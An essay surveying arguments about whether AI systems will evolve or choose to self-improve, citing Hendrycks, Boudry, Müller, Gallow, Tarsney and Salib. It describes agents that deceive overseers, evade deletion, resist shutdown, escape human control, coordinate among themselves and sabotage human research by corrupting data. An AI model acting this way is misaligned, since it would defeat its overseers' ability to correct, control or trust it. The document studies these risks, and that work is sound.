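In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), several years before his work on instrumental goals, Bostrom imagined a future in which minds run as software and can copy themselves quickly, so the population grows until resources are scarce. Anything that helps a mind earn resources and reproduce would then spread, and anything that uses resources without helping would tend to disappear.

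He describes two ways this could go badly. In the first, minds hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules that do the work better, until the society is technologically brilliant but nothing in it is conscious. In the second, minds remain conscious but give up humour, love, games and art because these take time away from work. Humans may have evolved such activities because they once helped to attract mates or allies, but the activities might bring no such advantage in an economy of software.

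Bostrom's argument resembles Land's, but favours a different trait. The systems that survive are those best at reproducing, and they are intelligent only to the extent that intelligence helps. A module with little intelligence that does one job cheaply could displace a much more intelligent mind. His argument therefore predicts more efficient workers, but doesn't by itself predict rising intelligence, faster AI research or better chips. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be worldwide coordination, perhaps through a singleton, to change which traits succeed.

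### Why companies would hand over control

People own today's AI systems and can switch them off, so an evolutionary argument needs to explain how selection would escape their control. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) attributes this to competition among the owners. He first describes an optimistic scenario, which he considers very unlikely, where a single well-meaning laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage anyone else from developing a version. Most AI agents then have the character that the laboratory's researchers intended. He argues that when there are many developers, no one group's intentions decide the outcome.

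Hendrycks's second story, which he also calls speculative, proceeds in small steps. Companies first use AI for tasks such as writing emails, and people check the results carefully. After months or years without a serious mistake, checking looks like a waste of money. A company whose system has written good advertisements from detailed instructions finds it can just ask for a new campaign based on past successes. Open-ended tasks like this need wider powers, so the company gives the system access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and authority to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to their competitors. Hendrycks expects competition between countries' militaries to have a similar effect.

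He then argues that selfish traits will spread among the agents. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it will generally do better. For similar reasons, Hendrycks expects successful agents to deceive people, seek power and avoid being switched off. An agent could make itself hard to remove by becoming essential to a power grid or a financial system. Careful developers wouldn't prevent this, because their agents would lose to less scrupulous ones.

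The second agent gains little if the authorities catch most offences and the fines are large, because a sensible agent would then rarely use its extra options. An agent that judged risk badly would do worse than the agent that always obeys. Customers may also pay more for an agent they can trust. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue, in a paper that Boudry describes in Quillette, that developers could select for docility even in a ruthless market.

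Once AI systems run the projects that develop new ones, they can improve themselves, and people have less influence over the next generation. A system could copy its code and edit the copy, and Hendrycks imagines changes coming hundreds or thousands of times an hour. The systems least constrained by their original programmers would improve fastest and also drift furthest from what those programmers intended. Less capable designs would disappear partly because companies copied the better ones, and this copying would also shorten the lead of whoever made an improvement.

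Hendrycks says that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. A thousand edits an hour would come to about 700 million in eighty years. But selection can act on an edit only after the edited system has run long enough to win or lose something. If a freight company needs a week to tell whether a new scheduler is better, eighty years allows about 4,200 successive generations. That is still very fast by biological standards, since eighty years is three or four human generations.

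His argument applies to AI research because companies that want better products have a reason to let AI systems do the research. The pressure comes from competition between companies, so the systems need no interest in research themselves. Hardware appears in the story only as a limit on how quickly systems can change.

### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry share many of Hendrycks's worries but ask a narrower question about when AI becomes able to evolve. In a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, they use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish between breeder and ecosystem settings and make different predictions about which traits spread in each.

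People who breed AI systems now select mostly for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts this with breeding livestock. Farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the animals' reproduction, and thousands of years of breeding have made domestic animals easier to control. Selecting AI systems for intelligence, it argues, also makes them more able to deceive people and escape, so a breeder who succeeds could create the ecosystem setting by accident.

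Imperfect control makes this worse by favouring copies that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a company repeatedly searches its network for unauthorised copies of a program. Each search deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 90 percent of a variant that hides better. If one copy in a thousand is the variant at the start, about half the surviving copies will be the variant after three searches. One proposal, for this reason, is that people should have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

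Müller and colleagues say that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. An efficient replicator would also eventually take resources that people need, because AI systems and people use some of the same ones.

None of this requires human-level intelligence, so the authors consider the ability to evolve more urgent than the arrival of human-level AI. Their example is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. The example supports their warning, but it also weakens the case that competition favours intelligence. If a virus can exploit a mammal, a small program that copies itself quickly might do better in an ecosystem setting than a large, clever one that needs expensive machines. In their account, the clearest pressure towards intelligence comes from human breeders who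 want intelligent systems.

They also give reasons to expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. One is that a program can pass on what it has learned and improve its successors by design, which is the Lamarckian inheritance that Farmer and Belin foresaw.

A program could also borrow code. Bacteria can gain a useful ability in one step by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria, a process called horizontal gene transfer. Stuff reports a suggestion that a large language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides them. Borrowing helps every lineage adapt faster, but it reduces the reward for inventing anything, because others can copy it.

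The argument applies to some AI research, since learning rules could evolve, and the paper discusses systems that improve their own learning rules and write code for software and robots. It doesn't apply to making better computer chips, because a program that spreads by occupying existing machines doesn't need a factory, and a faster chip would equally help any rival program that ran on it.

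## Why human choice might shape AI systems more than blind selection does

People currently decide which AI systems to train, copy, release and retire. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that this undermines Hendrycks's conclusion that natural selection would tend to produce selfish, power-seeking AI systems. They accept that AI development already meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but they think selection would tend to produce such systems only if it were blind, and selection by people isn't.

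### More and less Darwinian processes

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree that depends on several factors, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Slime moulds are a marginal case because they have no clear divide between generations. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

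Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from a textbook case of natural selection. Developers borrow from their rivals, so a model's ancestry looks more like a tangle than a branching tree. A new model may also be a complete redesign, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. The biggest difference is foresight, which affects both which variants people make and which they keep. They consider the choice of what to keep more important, because even random variation leads to different results when intelligent people, rather than blind selection, choose among the variants.

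A process can be only marginally Darwinian and still be dangerous. Weapons, for example, develop through design, borrowing and large leaps, and they have become far more destructive. But ranking processes by how Darwinian they are does show that evidence about wild animals is a poor guide to AI, so a forecast has to start from what the people who select AI systems want.

### The comparison with domestic animals

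Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide how each new one is made. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5; it did not evolve through GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

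In the wild, an instinct for self-preservation and a drive to get resources help almost any animal to leave offspring. Under domestication, the helpful traits are the ones the breeder likes. Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them. Lewontin's conditions hold for both wolves and spaniels, so meeting them doesn't determine which traits will spread. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

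They don't claim that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Hendrycks would answer that competition forces companies to breed systems they would rather not have. Boudry and Friederich reply that competitive industries can become safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the legal settlements after the Lockerbie bombing. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although early critics expected the race to build cheap reactors to erode safety. Boudry and Friederich attribute these results to regulation, liability law and customers who care about safety.

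The airline comparison is weaker than it looks because a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, while a company whose AI agent deceives somebody else may profit from the deception. Regulation and liability would therefore have to create much of the pressure on AI companies that passengers' fear puts on airlines. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and its developers don't understand its inner workings. On the lack of understanding, they point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous.

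Boudry and Friederich would worry only if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for survival and resources over many generations. They would then expect the systems to seek dominance and resist shutdown. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed freely.

One argument against selection staying blind for long is that a system intelligent enough to understand its own design could plan its descendants, making recursive self-improvement another kind of directed evolution. This is convincing for a single AI system with no rivals, but less so for a population of competitors. Companies plan too, and markets still eliminate the ones whose plans fail, without anybody choosing the result. Similarly, if ten AI systems each designed their own successors and competed for the same servers, every design would be deliberate, but the selection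 among them could still be blind.

### Selection for usefulness

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion by asking where values come from. He starts from the fact that a living thing must constantly rebuild itself or die. Natural selection has given organisms internal substitutes for selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks human values grew out of such selectors, which accumulated over billions of years.

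AI systems have no comparable history. Data centre staff keep the electricity on, and Heylighen says that if it failed, the program would stop without trying to restore it. Users' demands determine which systems survive, so AI evolves to be useful to them. Training on human feedback speeds this up by reinforcing the answers people like. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive or even sycophantic. He sees a danger in this, because chatbots have encouraged delusions and even suicide in some users.

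Sycophancy is also a problem for his argument. When people select AI systems for usefulness, they may get whatever wins their approval, including behavior they would reject on reflection. Human choice still shapes the systems in such cases, but not reliably in the ways people want.

Heylighen also rejects instrumental convergence. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, far too many to examine. A paperclip maximizer that tried to remove every obstacle would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots and everything else that might get in its way. Real intelligence copes by considering only what seems relevant. Language models learn what is relevant from human writing and absorb human values along with it, so a model asked to design a paperclip factory wouldn't suggest using people as raw material.

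This is a good argument against an agent that works out the best possible plan for a single goal, but the case for self-improvement requires much less than such an agent. A chess program can't examine every game, but it still assigns a queen a higher value than a pawn, because having a queen helps in most positions. "More computing power helps" is a similar rule, and a language model could easily learn it from human writing.

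### The exchange of 2026

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues objected that the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Boudry replied in the same journal with a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", which condenses an essay on his blog. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry addresses their objections one by one and supports their call to ban self-replicating agents from the wild. Müller and colleagues answered him in July.

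One objection was that nobody is in charge of breeding AI systems. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Boudry answers that domestication was usually like this too. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crops and breeds, often without meaning to, and their different tastes made evolution towards a single type less likely. He grants that some people will select AI for addictiveness or for getting past filters, but he compares this to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes and blames the harm on human intentions rather than blind evolution.

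Different tastes produce variety only in traits that people disagree about. Dog owners wanted many kinds of dog, but nearly every farmer wanted a bigger harvest. If most buyers of AI want more capability for their money, having many developers won't stop capability from rising. Having many developers also makes a trait harder to suppress, because one can keep selecting for it after another has stopped.

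Boudry argues that selecting for intelligence need not weaken human control, and gives chess programs as an example. People have selected them for ability for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. In his view, a desire to dominate would have to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example supports his claim that ability doesn't produce ambition. But a chess program can only play chess, while developers select general systems for skill at programming and persuasion, which would help a system escape control if it ever had a reason to.

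In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that usefulness and controllability conflict. An agent that asks permission before every step is easy to control but less useful than one that acts without asking. They also argue that breeders of complex AI can test only its behaviour, so they may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, but if customers gave the system a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

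Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always selected animals by their outward traits. That is true, but a developer who misjudges an AI system can release a million identical copies of it, which breeders didn't do with a dog they had misjudged.

The two sides disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues had said that current models already deceive, which makes it hard for people to know which systems are safe to keep. Boudry thinks these models mostly continue stories, so when given a scenario about a rogue AI, they write what a rogue AI would do. He adds that laboratories retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's fitness. Boudry and Friederich also call the argument circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from its breeders.

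Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that the system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself. Boudry answers that a deployed language model has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

That seems too strong. If a developer keeps whichever version scores best on a test, and one version scores best by misleading the testers, that version's future depends on deceiving them. This is true even if the version doesn't want anything, so the argument isn't circular. Retraining removes only the deception that people notice.

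Boudry agrees with his opponents that attempts to wipe out escaped AI systems would favour the ones best at surviving. But he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Humans did wipe out many large animals in the late Pleistocene, but Boudry says that escaped AI systems would face domesticated ones working for people.

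This defence depends on the domesticated systems keeping up with the escaped ones. Every improvement in the escaped systems would give people a reason to breed more capable defenders, so the arms race would advance AI even if people kept control of most of it.

The two sides also disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry calls the comparison overblown, since the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, while AI has always been under human control. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that rewrites its own code, has to do well on tests that people chose. Müller and colleagues respond that some models have already copied themselves in tests, which isn't evolution but could allow it to begin. They argue that when some experts think society could collapse, governments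 should prepare for the worst. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, and blames exaggerated fear of nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

Neither side has measured how close any system is. Rana and Singh suggest five things to check:

- whether the system can create new instances by itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, code or other parts persist in later versions;
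- whether it can change those parts;
- what the rewards, benchmarks or markets around it favour;
- what access it has to browsers, cloud servers, robots and other outside tools.

Even a very clever system can't go feral if it can't make new instances, but a much weaker one with all five properties might.

### When selection rewards helping people

Boudry and Friederich assume that breeders can favour the traits they want. Lo and Zhao use their coevolution model to work out how well people must select for the traits they want when helping people puts an AI system at a disadvantage.

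The individuals in the model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and use, lasting a few months to a year. In each generation, an instance either provides a service to people or puts all its resources into replication. Lo and Zhao call these actions aligned and self-directed. The inherited trait is the share of a lineage's instances that take the aligned action.

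In a normal generation, a self-directed instance has m successors and an aligned one has m(1 − c), where c is the fraction of successors it loses by helping. But with probability p, a shock such as a fault in shared weights affects the whole lineage, and instances then need outside help to recover. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they reward helping.

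Helping therefore works like insurance. Suppose shocks come in 2 percent of generations, helping reduces an instance's successors by 10 percent, people always recognise which instances helped, and no instance can restore itself. A wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A wholly aligned lineage survives every shock but has 10 percent fewer successors in each normal generation. If a fifth of the instances help, the lineage has only 2 percent fewer successors in each normal generation, and people restore that fifth after a shock. In the long run, this lineage outgrows the wholly aligned one by about 5 percent per generation, and no other mixture grows faster.

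People make mistakes, however, and every self-directed instance they restore gets the insurance free. If restoration is the only reward, and lineages can't restore themselves, selection favours an aligned share of

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative and one if it is greater than one. The second term measures how much those mistakes weaken the reason to help. With the same shock rate and cost, the results are:

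| Accuracy of human reward | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 14.6% |
| 90% | 7.75% |
| 85% | 0% |

The threshold is about 85.5 percent, so people could do far better than chance (50 percent) and selection would still not favour helping them.

In this example, selection also favours giving no help once a lineage's own capacity for recovery reaches about a fifth of what people can provide, even if people never make mistakes. Lo and Zhao also let lineages invest in that capacity. When investment gives more protection than helping does for the same sacrifice, the most successful lineages stop helping altogether. Such investment is the closest thing in the model to self-improvement, and it spreads because it makes lineages less dependent on people.

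Breeders can do better than rescue after a failure by also rewarding help in normal generations. If the reward adds B times an instance's usual number of successors, selection favours complete alignment whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. With a cost c of 10 percent and an accuracy s of 90 percent, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough. Customers could provide this reward by paying more for helpful systems, which supports Boudry and Friederich's view of markets.

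Punishment is harder to get right. Lo and Zhao consider lineages that pretend to be aligned and lineages that replicate where people can't control them. In their example, people misjudge 10 percent of the instances that don't fake or escape. Instances that really help people win only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of an offender's successors. With a smaller penalty, self-directed instances do better. With a larger one, the fakes win, because people sometimes punish honest instances by mistake, while faking carries a fixed disadvantage but avoids punishment altogether. So laboratories can select against deception, as Boudry rightly says, but severe penalties combined with imperfect tests can favor systems that are better at deceiving.

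Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions because the costs and shock rates are hard to estimate. The model doesn't include intelligence as a variable, so it can't predict whether helpful systems would also become more capable.

### Breeding for skill at AI research and chip design

Human choice can still favor more capable systems. Developers want AI that can program and do research, and chip companies want AI that designs better circuits, so both have reason to copy the versions that do these tasks best. Heylighen expects self-improvement to bring diminishing returns in understanding societies, markets or the weather, where more thought can't replace missing data. But he accepts that more compute greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as coding and proving theorems. Much of AI research and chip design is similarly well structured, because developers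 can measure whether a program runs faster or a circuit uses less power.

Under domestication, lineages that are good at improving AI and hardware could still prevail, as long as people want those skills and will pay for them. But domestication removes the support for the earlier claim that selection would make the systems seek improvement for their own sake, or against people's wishes. As in Hendrycks's account, competition between the companies that breed the systems would still push AI forward, because if one company stopped selecting for research ability, its rivals could continue.

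It can be hard to breed for skill without also breeding for motivation. Farmers who kept the best sheepdogs ended up with dogs that are eager to herd, some of which try to herd children. A developer who keeps the agents that produce the most research may likewise favour agents that look for more compute and persist when stuck. These tendencies would come from the developer's choices rather than a struggle to survive, but they could still appear where nobody wanted them.

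Human choice gives more reason than blind selection to expect AI systems to improve computer hardware, because a company that owns a chip factory has a strong incentive to breed systems that improve its chips.

Human control over which AI systems get developed also doesn't rule out a system reasoning its way to self-improvement. A company that selects for planning ability might get a system that can work out, without any instinct for survival, that a faster chip would help with the task its users gave it. Boudry and Friederich don't cover this argument, known as instrumental convergence, in their paper, but Boudry calls it weak and speculative in his essay.

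## Why a rational system might decline to improve itself

The philosopher Gallow, like Thorstad, separates what would be useful to a system from what the system is likely to pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he argues against instrumental convergence with the example of a billion dollars, which would help most people get what they want. Few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. If a system's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its mind would only delay the delivery.

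### Goals drawn at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we knew nothing about its goals. He lists all the ways the world might turn out, including what Sia itself does, and gives each a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. He draws these numbers at random, under three conditions:

- every outcome has the same expected number;
- a number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it;
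- the number for one outcome reveals nothing about the number for any other.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If its only choice is whether to upgrade itself, it is as likely to decline the upgrade as to choose it.

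With three or more acts to choose from, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. The value of an act with a certain outcome is a single random number. The value of an act that could equally well lead to any of four outcomes is the average of four random numbers, which tends to be closer to the middle, so the act is less likely to be the best or the worst. Suppose Sia can carry on as it is, switch to another task, or redesign its mind. The first two have certain outcomes, and the redesign could equally well lead to any of four. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, Sia chooses the redesign about 28 percent of the time and each of the others about 36 percent. Gallow thinks cognitive enhancement is usually unpredictable, because Sia can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. That makes Sia slightly less likely to choose enhancement than other acts.

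He finds two more biases. One is towards Sia keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between A and B, and a change of desires would make it choose A. If it keeps its desires, it will choose whichever it now likes better. If the values it now places on the three possible outcomes (A with its old desires, B with its old desires, and A with new ones) are random, keeping its desires is best two times out of three.

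The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia sees a different prize on each of 20 days and can take only one, the first day's prize is the best only one time in 20, so Sia will nearly always wait. Gallow warns against taking this bias as strong support for self-improvement. If playing Russian roulette led to further choices and staying safe ended the game, the same bias would make Sia likely to play. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources.

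A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that even if any one plan that starts with better technology is no more likely to be best than any one plan that doesn't, almost all the best plans could still start with better technology. Gallow replied that there might be more plans of that kind, which would make it more likely that one of them is best, but that they would also leave more to chance, which would make it less likely. He didn't know which effect would be larger.

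How often a rational system would choose to improve itself seems to depend on what sort of goals we draw at random. Suppose a system has ten turns, and on each it can move a dial up one notch, down one notch, or not at all. It can also spend the first turn on an upgrade that makes every later move ten notches long. If it has a separate random preference for every possible sequence of moves, it upgrades a quarter of the time, because there are four possible first moves. But if it only wants the dial to end up as close as possible to a target, and the target is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100, upgrading is the best first move for about 85 percent of targets.

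Real goals are more like the second kind. A freight scheduler's goal depends on the cost of shipping and hardly at all on the exact sequence of steps. So Gallow is right that knowing nothing about a system's goals gives us no reason to expect self-improvement, but we usually know something about them. The dial example also assumes that the upgrade works and leaves the system's target unchanged.

### When power is a useful prediction

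Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence than Gallow does. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even at a small risk.

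Tarsney applies this to free information, which never reduces an agent's range. This includes improvements in thinking that let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. By this reasoning, better judgement is a form of power, as long as the agent gives up nothing to get it and its goals stay the same.

But most real choices involve giving something up. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, with the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that likes every outcome except one will want the first position, while an agent that likes only one will want the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents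 whose goals we don't know. An upgrade that makes a system better at some things but delays others may likewise be impossible to rank.

Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could gain near-absolute power, because such power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Tarsney thinks it may be of little use for predicting the behavior of agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other good options. This is a problem for any argument that combines instrumental convergence with competition, since competing systems are in that situation.

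Theorems by Turner and colleagues imply that most reward functions favour keeping options open over shutdown, but Thorstad doubts that they predict much even for a single agent. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. But an agent could sensibly value Dreamland's states about equally because they are much alike, so we can't predict what it will do by counting states. By the same reasoning, an upgrade that opens up a thousand new options is worth little to a system that doesn't care about the differences between them. Thorstad adds that the reward functions the theorems count, which are made by shuffling rewards among states, are relevant to a real agent only if training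 could easily have produced them.

Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. His objection that an agent may care too much about other things to do this is weaker against modest self-improvement, since a system can make its own code more efficient without harming anyone. Defenders of instrumental convergence can therefore accept much of what Thorstad says and still agree with the book website page *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." Tarsney also notes that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That chance would not be enough to show that AI systems in general will try to improve themselves.

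### A successor with different goals

A system may have good reason to want more intelligence and still hesitate, because the improved version might have different goals. The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that people's usual reasons to fear a more capable AI system also apply to an AI system considering a more capable successor. Those reasons are that intelligence doesn't determine goals, that capable systems tend to seek resources, and that it is hard to give a system exactly the goals one intends. If they hold, a system that builds a smarter successor takes the same risk as the people who built it.

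A system may not be able to preserve its goal just by giving its successor the same objective function, the formula that scores behaviour in training. Salib considers a paperclip-making system that does this. If the formula credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, the successor is a stronger competitor for the same steel. Even if the two share a single score, their goals may conflict, because the goal a system learns can differ from the formula that trained it. The first system scored well by bending wire into clips, and may have come to value bending. Its successor might find that casting clips from metal scores better, and come to value casting. The first system would then see the successor's casting as a waste of metal, even though it improves the score.

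Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and have produced it in experiments. In one experiment Salib describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. When the researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A large model's learned goals are hard to copy into a new design because they are spread across billions of weights in a form that is very hard to read.

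Whether a system would act on this worry depends on which abilities it gains first. Salib expects it to recognise the risk before it can improve itself, since deliberate self-improvement requires it to understand that it has goals and that another system might have different ones. He expects it to learn only later how to pass on its goals reliably, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with particular goals. In the meantime, it could improve itself but wouldn't want to. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

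AI systems have so far had little say in whether they are improved. Developers already use them to help design successors, and a system can do this work as an assigned task without considering whether the successor will share its goals. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human ability themselves, so his argument about what systems would choose is not a prediction that AI research will slow down.

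Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge the assumption that a rational system would protect its goals. They argue that an agent doesn't fail to pursue one of its goals by abandoning it, because after the change it no longer has that goal. If they are right, a system could accept an upgrade that changed its goals without being irrational.

The timing matters less if the system chooses by comparing expected results. A freight scheduler deciding today whether to upgrade will compare how much cheap freight each choice would lead to, so it has a reason now to reject an upgrade that would make it lose interest in freight. One reader replied to the paper that the dispute is over words, since the worrying systems are those that care about a result the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder.

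### Improvements that carry less risk

Some improvements endanger a system's goals more than others. Retraining a system or designing a new one could change its goals, but running the same program on a faster chip gives the same answers sooner. A system could also replace one of its routines with a quicker one after proving that the two always give the same result.

Salib calls better hardware a limited and relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement, but he sees two difficulties. The system might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. Running much faster might also change the system's priorities. A simulated human brain running very fast would find the outside world painfully slow and would face different choices from the person it was modeled on, so it might come to want different things.

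Neither difficulty rules out much ordinary improvement. A system can rent faster machines that already exist, and doubling its speed is a much smaller change than multiplying it by a million. A program that doesn't learn while it runs also keeps the same weights on any chip, although it may behave differently in the new situations it meets.

Making copies of itself can be risky for a system, even though the copies start with the same goals. If each copy cares only about the metal it bends itself, for example, the copies are rivals. Salib thinks such self-centred goals are likely, since training usually rewards a system for what it does and not for what others do. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members want.

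Another approach is to improve in small steps and undo any step that changes the goals. In a discussion of a shorter version of the paper, Salib objects that a system whose goals have changed wouldn't want to change them back. Before it starts improving, the system could leave an unchanged copy of itself in charge of the off switch, but the copy would have to stay in control of something increasingly smarter than itself, which is the same problem people face with AI.

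A cautious system has more reason to look for faster hardware than to redesign its mind, because a redesign puts its goals at risk. This doesn't necessarily give it more reason to design new chips.

### What competition does to the choice

Suppose a system judges its options by its present goals, and leaving itself unchanged is worth v0. Improving itself is worth v1 if those goals survive the change, which has probability p, and nothing if they don't. Improving is the better choice when p × v1 is greater than v0, or equivalently when p is greater than v0/v1.

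| Situation | v0 | v1 | Improve if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious rivals | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Rivals will overtake it unless it improves | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Rivals improve too and take much of the gain | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |

Suppose a system values improving itself at 100 if its goals survive and 0 if they don't, and values declining to improve at 80. With no rivals, it should improve only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its goals will survive. If rivals would take most of its servers and customers unless it improved, declining is worth only 20. The threshold then falls to 20 percent, so the system should improve even if its goals will probably be lost. But if the rivals improve as well, success is worth only 30, and the threshold rises to about 67 percent. Competition makes improvement more attractive only when it reduces the value of declining by a larger proportion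 than the value of success. If rivals halved both original values, the threshold would stay at 80 percent.

A successor with different goals could also be worse than nothing, because it might use its abilities against the original system's goals. If such a successor is worth w, the threshold becomes (v0 − w)/(v1 − w). When w is −100, the three thresholds in the table rise to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.92.

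Competition can also affect which improvement a system chooses. Suppose a system has no rivals, and any upgrade that changes its goals is worth nothing. A full redesign is worth 100 if it preserves those goals, which is 85 percent likely. A faster chip is worth 90 if it preserves them, which is 99 percent likely. The redesign has an expected value of 85 and the chip 89.1, so the system should choose the chip over the redesign. But if rivals appear and the chip alone isn't enough to keep up, the chip might be worth only 40. If the redesign is still worth 100, the system should then choose it despite the greater risk.

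### Whether rivals could hold back together

Two systems that both fear losing their goals might do better if neither improved. Suppose each gets 80 if both hold back. If only one improves, it gets 100 if its goals survive, and the other gets 20. If both improve, each gets 30 if its goals survive. What they should do depends on p:

- Below 0.67, each does better to hold back whatever the other does.
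- Between 0.67 and 0.8, each does better to do the same as the other, so restraint is stable if each trusts the other to hold back.
- Above 0.8, each does better to improve whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off. At 0.9, each can expect 27 instead of the 80 it would get if both held back.

Game theorists call the middle case a stag hunt and the last a prisoner's dilemma. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, which he thinks is somewhat easier to resolve.

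In a stag hunt, how much a system needs to trust the other depends on p. When p is 0.75, a system should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than 67 percent likely to improve. When p is 0.79, a 22 percent chance is enough to make improving the better choice. Restraint also gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If five rivals are each independently 95 percent likely to hold back, there is about a 23 percent chance that at least one improves. Salib expects coordination to be easy at first, because only one or a few systems will be able to improve themselves. But people would keep building more. He suggests that the existing systems might then sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, so restraint among AI systems wouldn't necessarily be good for people.

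AI systems might be able to build trust in ways that people can't. Salib mentions that they could show each other their code, and that a system could predict an exact copy of itself by considering what it would do in the copy's place. In the prisoner's dilemma at 0.9, two exact copies in the same situation would make the same choice. Their options are therefore 80 each or 27 each, and they should hold back. But competing companies' models aren't exact copies, so they would need to inspect each other.

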